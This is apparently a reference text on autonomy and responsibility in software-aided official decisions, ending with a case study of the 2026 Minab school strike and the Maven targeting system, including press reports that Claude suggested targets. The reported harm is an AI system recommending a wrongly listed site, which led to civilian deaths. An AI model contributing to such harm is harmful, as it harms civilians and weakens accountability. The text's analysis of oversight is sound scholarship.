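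Raz was writing about people running their own lives, but his conditions can be adapted to officials deciding cases. An official presumably has the mental abilities, but also needs an adequate range of options, reasons they can assess, and freedom from pressure towards one answer. An adequate range depends on how much the options differ as well as how many there are. A recruiter with 15 applicants from the same two universities still has a narrow range.

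| Design | Options | Reasons | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Removes the decision on cases that skip review | Hides those cases | Little on the remaining cases |
| Queue | Removes cases if time runs out | Suggests importance without explaining it | Favours whoever comes first |
| Shortlist | Removes everyone who is not on it | Prevents comparison with those left out | Little, unless the list is ranked |
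| Label | Leaves them all | Adds a reason the reader may be unable to check | Some, if others can compare the decision with the label |
| Default | Leaves them all on paper | May add none | Strong, if departing from it takes extra work or approval |

The conditions for autonomy can vary separately. Austria's planned service menu would have reduced advisers' options, even though they could see and discuss the score. Canada hides its sorting rules from visa officers, which protects them from pressure but also keeps them from knowing the reasons for the sorting. Kentucky's recommendation gave judges little new information, but they could point to it if they were criticized for releasing someone.

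### Someone has to arrange the files

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge" in 2008, use "choice architecture" to mean the setting in which people encounter their options. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front, whether fruit or chocolate cake. Files also have to come in some order. Order of arrival favours people who apply early, and alphabetical order favours Abbott over Young. On this view, an agency cannot avoid arranging its cases, so it should ask whether the arrangement is a good one.

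A good arrangement can also free attention for judgement. Suppose a caseworker has 600 minutes for 100 files, or six minutes each. Software correctly identifies 60 simple files that need only one minute. The other 40 then get

(600 − 60) / 40 = 13.5 minutes each

This more than doubles the time for each hard file. But if managers respond by giving her 200 files, 120 of them simple, each hard file gets (600 − 120)/80 = 6 minutes again. The sort improves her judgement only if the agency lets her spend the saved time on hard files. The score in the Colorado child-protection trial seemed to help in this way.

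One answer to Thaler and Sunstein is that an agency must put its files in some order but doesn't have to steer its staff. A random order puts someone first, but it doesn't favour the same kind of person every day. Their definition of a nudge also excludes anything that forbids an option, so it fits a label or an easily changed default much better than a gate. Unlike a cafeteria customer, who can pass over the fruit and take the cake, an applicant at the bottom of a pile can't make the recruiter look at their application.

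### Steering that adapts to the reader

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, accepts that data-driven guidance is a form of nudging but argues that it is far more powerful than nudges such as the arrangement of food in a cafeteria. She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, but the hump is the same for everyone and slows ambulances too. When a driver ignores the navigation program, it calculates a new route from the car's current position. Such programs adjust to the individual's behaviour and to trends in the whole population. They also send data back to the company, which can steer millions of people at once. Yeung's examples include software that helps enforcement officials set inspection priorities.

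Whether the order of a list is fixed matters for autonomy because people can learn to correct for a fixed order. A recruiter who knows that the files are in alphabetical order can start from Z. She can't easily correct for an order that changes according to which files she opened yesterday.

However, most of the public systems described so far are closer to speed humps. Kentucky's points rule produced the same risk level whichever judge was on the phone, and the Austrian regression did not adapt to the adviser. Some agencies retrained their models on staff decisions, but the retrained models reflect the habits of a whole office rather than those of one reader. A recruiting site that reordered candidates after every click would fit Yeung's account much better. Even that could be described as a long series of ordinary nudges with feedback, which would make the difference one of degree. Yeung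 is mainly concerned with companies that steer users for profit, and the same concern applies to an agency when a vendor's interests shape the ranking.

### Discretion moves to the designers

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described police officers, social workers, judges and teachers as "street-level bureaucrats". They have to adapt general rules to particular people, and Lipsky argued that their choices effectively become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in some large agencies these officials had vanished, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that a speed camera can't let a speeding driver off with a warning, as a police officer can.

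The argument is persuasive because a design choice affects so many cases. Kentucky's choice of 14 points rather than 4 changed the recommendation for defendants across the state, whereas a lenient judge changes the outcome only for the defendants in one courtroom. Programmers may not think of such choices as policy. Someone who picks healthcare costs as the outcome to predict, for example, may see it as a question of which data are available.

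But some discretion remains on the front line. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue that discretion in software systems collects wherever the rules leave something uncertain. They draw on Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, whose rules covered almost everything except when the machines would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave these workers considerable power.

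In American criminal courts, judges decide what a risk score means, and some ignore, manipulate or openly criticise it. In Los Angeles, software ranked homeless people for housing using a survey, but data collectors in different agencies judged the same applicants differently, partly because of the applicants' attitude. On websites where software accepts or rejects workers' answers to small paid tasks, workers ask each other which answers it will accept.

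Bovens and Zouridis are therefore right about decisions that software makes from start to finish, such as many speeding fines. Where a person still decides, designers and front-line staff share the discretion, and some of it goes to people nobody thinks of as decision-makers. The Los Angeles data collectors, for example, could affect who got a home by how they filled in a form.

### When nobody can check the system

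A person may be formally entitled to disagree with a system but have no sensible way to do so. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven warns that people can come to depend on computers in a way that stops them thinking for themselves about what is right. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby 2009) sets out the argument in detail. The user has good reason to trust the system but cannot follow what it is doing. She has to decide quickly, without outside help. The software may contain errors, and she can't question it as she would a human expert. Van den Hoven calls this condition "epistemic enslavement".

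In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook it for a military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had identified it correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains didn't object because they thought the *Vincennes*'s advanced defence system had given its crew information that they themselves lacked.

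Such deference can be rational. Suppose an officer is right in 70 per cent of cases and the system in 90 per cent, with only two possible answers and independent errors. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

system right, officer wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

officer right, system wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

When the system and the officer disagree, the system is right 79 per cent of the time (0.27/0.34). An officer who knows only this should always follow the system, which makes her power to override it useless.

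Rooksby replies that this kind of dependence is very common. People rely on their mechanic and their glasses without losing their autonomy. The system also doesn't force anyone to believe it. An air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear can doubt the computer, even if she decides to act on its information. Even when people can't check information, they can often choose what to do with it. French police officers once shot dead the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. The officers may have had to accept the listing, but the computer hadn't recommended any course of action.

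The calculation also changes when the controller can see the runway for herself. If she is then right 98 per cent of the time, the two products become 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, so the system is right in only 16 per cent of disagreements. Her autonomy therefore depends heavily on having evidence of her own. Allegheny County's screeners had such evidence in the family's records, while a Kentucky judge who heard "moderate" over the phone had much less. An agency can give its staff more evidence of their own by providing the file and enough time to read it.

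### Two scores for the same college applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how closely experts follow a score when they also have the full file. The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2021–22. "Uncertainty" here means that two similarly accurate models can rate the same person differently. Admissions officers saw a single score from 1 to 10, with no margin of error, and didn't know which of two models had produced it.

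Both models used the same method to predict an applicant's chance of admission, but one was trained on one earlier year of applications and the other on two. After making standardised tests optional, the university wanted the score to help officers direct their limited attention. No score determined admission or rejection on its own, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters.

The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73 per cent, and the gap among these averaged about two points. For each applicant, chance determined which model's score the officers saw. Lee and colleagues could therefore calculate

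effect = admission rate when officers saw the higher score − rate when they saw the lower one

The effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. If the choice of score made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 21 times in 100. Larger disagreements between the models did not have consistently larger effects, and there was no clear effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

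The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so a higher score could still have raised their chances by up to a quarter.

Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers paid little attention to the score or took it seriously but ignored small differences. Applicants with high scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict admission. The experiment also didn't compare having a score with having none, or test whether the score affected which files officers read first.

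In the earlier hiring experiment, by contrast, members of the public largely copied biased recommendations. The admissions officers were professionals who had a rough score and no explicit recommendation. Other field evidence falls between these two results. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time.

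### Decisions that go against one's own values

An official under no pressure can still make a decision she would reject if she understood how it came about. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan calls a decision inauthentic when it goes against the decision-maker's values. An inauthentic decision can still be autonomous, since people can freely choose to act against their values.

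Karlan imagines a hiring manager, Hallie, who wants to hire someone competent and be fair to every applicant. A program cuts 250 applications to 15, and she interviews six and hires someone who does well. If the program rejected equally good people because of an irrelevant detail in their résumés, Hallie has broken her own commitment to fairness without knowing it.

In another version, a human assistant makes the first selection of résumés. Hallie notices that the chosen résumés have white-sounding names and degrees from elite colleges, and asks why. The assistant wanted the "right kind of people", so Hallie refuses to use the list. She can't question the program in this way, and its vendor treats its workings as a trade secret.

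Karlan also considers a version of Hallie who doesn't care about fairness and agrees with the assistant. Her decision is authentic, but there seems to be nothing good about it. Raz similarly held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this too strong as a general claim, but it is plausible for people who exercise power over others.

Karlan suggests avoiding opaque software where it isn't needed, using models that people can interpret, and teaching users how such programs tend to go wrong. Narrowing the options isn't always a problem, though. A doctor who takes a program's diagnosis as a first hypothesis and then runs her own tests can still act on her own values.

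The comparison with the assistant is too favourable to people, because many assistants could not honestly explain why they preferred one résumé to another. If Hallie read all 250 applications herself, her own bias could make her unfair without her noticing. Software could bring her decisions closer to her values or further from them, depending on its design, and she would need test results for the particular program to know which.

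### What the person judged can claim

The person judged can also lose autonomy, for instance when employers who use the same score all reject the same applicant. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham examine what institutions owe people as autonomous agents. One of their cases is Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin police caught in 2013 after he fled a crashed stolen car with a man who had fired a shotgun into a house. Loomis denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, the program in the ProPublica dispute. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

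COMPAS uses facts such as earlier arrests, employment, criminal associates and age at first arrest. If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, a defendant with that score may be one of the other 40. He can object that a longer sentence would punish him partly for what other people did. The report on Loomis also included a warning in which the developer described the program's limits and explained that it was meant to identify offenders who could benefit from intervention.

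Rubel and colleagues judge a rule by whether the people subject to it could reasonably endorse it. A rule that uses group statistics can pass this test. A tenant could accept that inspectors read another report before theirs, if the score predicts danger well and a mistake delays the inspection by a few days. A Dutch parent could hardly accept losing a year's childcare benefit over one missing document. Sentencing is a difficult case for scores because prison is a severe penalty, nobody can change their age at first arrest, and a sentence is supposed to respond to what the defendant did. The test's weakness is that reasonable people may disagree about what they could endorse, and those who gain from a rule will find it easier to accept.

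Rubel and colleagues also argue for rights to information. Without it, people can't correct a wrong entry or plan their lives around the rule.

Applicants in the college experiment could also complain that their scores depended partly on which years of data the university used to train its model. An applicant who scored 4 might have scored 6 if the university had chosen different years. This probably made little difference, because officers read the files and no score excluded anyone. If the university had rejected everyone below 5, the choice of training data would have decided some applications. Those applicants might have accepted an open lottery among equally good candidates, but not one that looked like a measurement of merit.

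### Does an unaided official see an individual?

Officials can judge people by their group even without software, though people who demand to be treated as individuals often assume otherwise. The British visa office that referred every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker judged them this way, without any statistics to support the rule. Officials generalise from the cases they happen to remember, and nobody can inspect those memories for errors.

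A judge who learns more about a defendant is still generalising from other people, but from a narrower group. Suppose 60 per cent of high scorers reoffend, and the judge learns that one of them has completed drug treatment. If 35 per cent of high scorers who complete treatment reoffend, the judge has a better estimate, but it is still based on what other people did and does not reveal what this defendant will do.

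An official can still notice a fact that the form has no box for, ask about it and listen to the answer. Lee and colleagues cite a trial at Georgia State University, where software helped advisers decide which students to contact. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information the software did not have.

The person judged therefore has a stronger claim to a hearing than to a decision made without comparing them to other people. They can reasonably ask that, before a serious decision, someone with the power to change the outcome considers what is unusual about their case. An official working without software, with six minutes per file, may be unable to do that, and people left off a shortlist never get such a hearing. Software that settles simple cases in people's favour could make these hearings more common, if the agency spends the saved time on the people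 who stand to lose the most.

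## Who answers for a decision that software prepared

People at the site of a planned air strike have no chance to contest it, so their protection depends on the checks that analysts and officers make beforehand. Software can now propose targets faster than people can examine them. If a strike kills civilians by mistake, the officer who approved it, the commander who set the pace, the analysts who kept the records and the company that wrote the software can each blame someone else. Answering for the deaths can mean explaining them, accepting blame or paying compensation, and these duties may fall on different people.

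### From sensor data to an approved strike

In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions.

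Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A person then approves or rejects the strike. The software's output is therefore both a queue and a recommendation. A false positive here is a strike on a place that is not a military target, and no appeal can reverse it.

Fixed sites such as military bases usually get more scrutiny than moving targets. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has compiled a list of these sites over decades, and that military lawyers examine it. Reviewers recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, which leave less time for checks.

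### How long a reviewer has

The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press accounts don't give the number of reviewers, so the following figures are only an illustration. If people review targets around the clock,

seconds per target = reviewers on duty × 86,400 / (targets × approvals per target)

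For 1,000 targets in a day, this gives:

| Reviewers on duty | One approval per target | Two approvals per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5 | 432 seconds | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 1,728 seconds | 864 seconds |

Twenty reviewers would have almost half an hour for each target, which is longer than a British visa officer had for a red application. The actual time could be longer, because staff can check fixed sites days ahead, or much shorter, because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they reject four for every one they approve, the time per target falls to a fifth.

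The result also depends on whether the military assigns the staff that software frees to check the software's suggestions. Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, has said that Maven cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small". Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, said that the software recommends targets faster in some ways than "the speed of thought", according to Fortune (2026).

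### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the deaths at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays what officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg. Walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the compound, and satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings for years. Some analysts noticed the change, but it never reached the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder, which cites a Los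 Angeles Times report that the military's systems did not share the information.

Press accounts disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role. But The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

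Later accounts gave the software a larger role. O'Connor summarises press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm also contributed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators identified stale satellite imagery as a factor.

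Most of these accounts are compatible. People may have left an error in the record, Maven may have turned that record into a recommendation, and reviewers may have trusted the recommendation. If so, the software helped cause the strike even though it worked as designed.

More time might not have helped the reviewers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated records. Reviewers who check each target only against its record will approve all ten, no matter how long they take or how many of them sign off. If they also check recent images that reveal eight of the ten changes, they will approve only two of those targets. A person can catch false positives, as in the housing example, but needs evidence that does not come from the source of the error.

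The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. An early military finding called the strike a "targeting error" (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Report*). A fuller investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been almost finished for months, but that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the elections on 3 November. Most of what the public knows about Maven's role therefore comes from unnamed officials, and the published findings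 could change that account.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms caused by machines. Normally a manufacturer answers for a machine's defects and an operator for how they use it, because both can predict and control what the machine does. But a program that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

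The reported failures in Minab don't fit this argument well. Anyone who knew how targeting software works could have predicted that an outdated record would produce a bad recommendation. The argument would be stronger if an image-recognition program had mistaken a school for a barracks and no engineer could find out why.

Even then, critics reply, designers and commanders can fill the gap. Designers decide how thoroughly to test a program, and commanders decide whether to use one whose errors they can't predict individually. They can still estimate how often it will be wrong. Suppose one approved target in 1,000 is a mistake. An officer who approves 50 targets has a

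1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

or roughly 5 per cent chance of ever approving a wrong one. A commander who orders 13,000 strikes should expect 13 mistakes. The officer could hardly have foreseen the mistake, but the commander could have predicted that some would happen and either slowed the strikes or added checks.

This reply makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, which is not quite the same as being to blame for a particular child's death. Commanders took such risks long before they had software, and nobody can fight a war without taking some. They should be judged on whether they took reasonable precautions. If the reported cuts to civilian-harm staff weakened the checks, whoever ordered the cuts shares the blame.

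Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contributed to a decision. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The analyst who flagged the site in 2019 apparently did the right thing. The people who maintained the database may never have seen the note, and the final reviewer may have seen an entry that looked sound. Large organisations had this problem before they used AI, but software adds more people to the chain, some of them at a private company.

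Compensation is easier to assign than blame because a state can owe it for what its forces did even if no individual committed a crime. According to EconoTimes, a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But convicting a person would require evidence of what that person knew or intended.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish fears that the blame will fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers instead.

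One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control of the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, although years of relying on automation had left them poorly prepared.

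In targeting, the officer who approves the strike is the obvious person to hold responsible. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision about Minab, EconoTimes reports. He may well be right, but his statement doesn't show whether that person saw the playground in a recent image or only a database entry marked "Revolutionary Guard".

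So far, public blame has been divided. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build the target lists, while the headline in IBTimes UK named the AI system. Elish's concept explains why the last person in the chain is easy to blame. That person may still be at fault, since an officer who approved targets without reading the files would deserve some of the blame whatever others had done.

### Hiding a choice behind a tool

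An institution can also shift blame onto the software. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. It happens when someone responsible for a decision gives part of it to a tool, presents the tool as neutral or reliable, and so avoids having to explain the result. One of their examples is algorithms that evaluate American schoolteachers. A school that dismisses a teacher because of a low score may never have to explain why the score justified the dismissal.

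Using a tool is not in itself laundering. A commander who says "I relied on Maven, and here is why I thought that was safe" has explained the decision. Saying only that the AI chose the school would hide several human choices, including how often to update the records, how many people to employ to prevent civilian harm and how many targets to strike in a day. The Dutch government could similarly have blamed its benefits model for losses that came mainly from its own recovery rules.

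The American government does not seem to have used this excuse officially, because it has hardly explained the strike at all. By early July it had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, according to the Associated Press (2026). By staying silent, the government can avoid the questions without mentioning software. It could have explained what it knew before deciding whom to blame, since an explanation doesn't require anyone to be guilty.

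Vendors can also shift responsibility to their customers, as Workday did when it argued that employers make the hiring decisions. Palantir may bear some responsibility even if Maven handled its data properly, depending on the system's design, for example whether it showed reviewers how old a record was and warned them when newer images contradicted it. Such a warning would have been useful even though Palantir did not write the database entry.

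### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask whether people control a system in a way that makes them responsible for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
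- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

"System" here includes the people and procedures as well as the software. Having someone press a button is therefore not enough for control, because that person may understand neither the software nor the target. The conditions also allow control without a person at the last step, if the system reliably stops when its users would want it to.

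In Minab, one relevant reason was that soldiers must not attack a school, and the relevant fact was that the site had become one. Albergotti's military experts say that officers would have removed the site from the target list if they had identified it as a school. The procedure therefore seems to have accounted for the reason, but it missed the fact because what analysts had noticed did not reach the database. Adding another officer at the end of the procedure would not have fixed this, but requiring a recent check of every site on the list might have.

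One failure does not prove that nobody was in control. The crew of the *Vincennes* also acted on a false belief when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and no AI was involved. Tracking has to be judged by how the system behaves across many cases, including cases where a record is wrong. An inquiry could test this by putting other outdated entries through the same procedure and counting how many the reviewers catch.

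Tracing would require the inquiry to identify someone who knew both that Maven relied on old records and that they would answer for the consequences. The officer who approved the strike may have known only that they would answer for it, and an engineer at Palantir may have known only about the old records. If nobody knew both, the fault lies with the people who organised the work that way, and a senior commander could have prevented this by training the approving officers.

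The tracking condition also has a weakness. A commander may care more about speed than about avoiding civilian deaths, and software that responds perfectly to those priorities is under the commander's control but still dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the reasons must be morally relevant ones. But then people have to agree on which reasons count and how much, and in a war they often don't.

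### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee the software so that people keep control. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. They often follow the software's bad advice and override its good advice.

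Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can legitimise systems that an agency should not use at all. The agency can reassure the public that a person always decides, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. These assurances help to get a poor system approved, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame the overseer.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He thinks the public or its representatives should then be able to review the proposal and reject it. He doesn't conclude that software should decide alone.

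The cases in this reference partly support Green. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm. But child-protection workers in Allegheny County who used the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, so oversight can work when people have evidence of their own. Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that the rules give a court or a victim's family someone to question. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and that duty would mean little if no person had to carry it out.

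These replies justify keeping a person in the process, but they don't show that a particular reviewer can do the job, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. That demand is hard to meet in war, because much of the information is secret and the next enemy may hide its bases differently from the last. But an army could test its reviewers in exercises by adding schools and hospitals to the list of proposed targets and counting how many the reviewers reject.

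It could also investigate what its strikes hit. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis added that militaries don't get software features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the software was introduced, but other changes in the fighting may explain that.

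Such checks should measure the number of mistakes as well as the error rate, because software can increase the number of strikes. Suppose an air force used to strike 100 targets in a period and got 2 per cent wrong, which is two mistakes. With new software it strikes 1,000 in the same period and gets 1 per cent wrong, which is ten mistakes. The air force can truthfully say that it has halved its error rate, although it now hits five times as many wrong places.

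### What an officer needs to be fairly blamed

An officer deserves blame for approving a wrong target only if the officer had a real chance to recognise the mistake and stop the strike. The officer needs enough time to examine the file, and a commander can provide it by limiting how many targets each officer receives. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, an officer on a ten-hour shift can handle 40 targets. With 200 targets, the officer has three minutes for each, and much of the blame for missed mistakes belongs to whoever assigned them.

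The officer also needs information that could show the software to be wrong, such as a recent image from a separate source, the date of the last check, and an explanation of how the program tends to fail. An officer who has all this and doesn't look at it is much more blameworthy than one who has only the program's summary.

An officer who has doubts must have the authority to act on them. If only a general can remove a target from the list, and the general is asleep, the officer can report the problem but can't prevent the strike. Someone who lacks time, information or authority may still be partly to blame for signing without protest, because others will take the signature to mean that a check took place. The officer could refuse to sign, or record that there was no time for a proper check.

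Refusing is only a realistic option if it doesn't damage the officer's career. In the Croydon visa office, managers reviewed decisions that went against the software's rating, so agreeing was easier. Targeting could produce the same pressure without any such rule. Suppose an officer holds back 20 targets, two of which are schools. The army will record 20 delayed strikes but not the two schools saved, because nobody went back to find out what the sites were. If analysts later investigated a sample of the targets that officers had held back, as well as those they had approved, a careful officer would have evidence that the delays had prevented mistakes.
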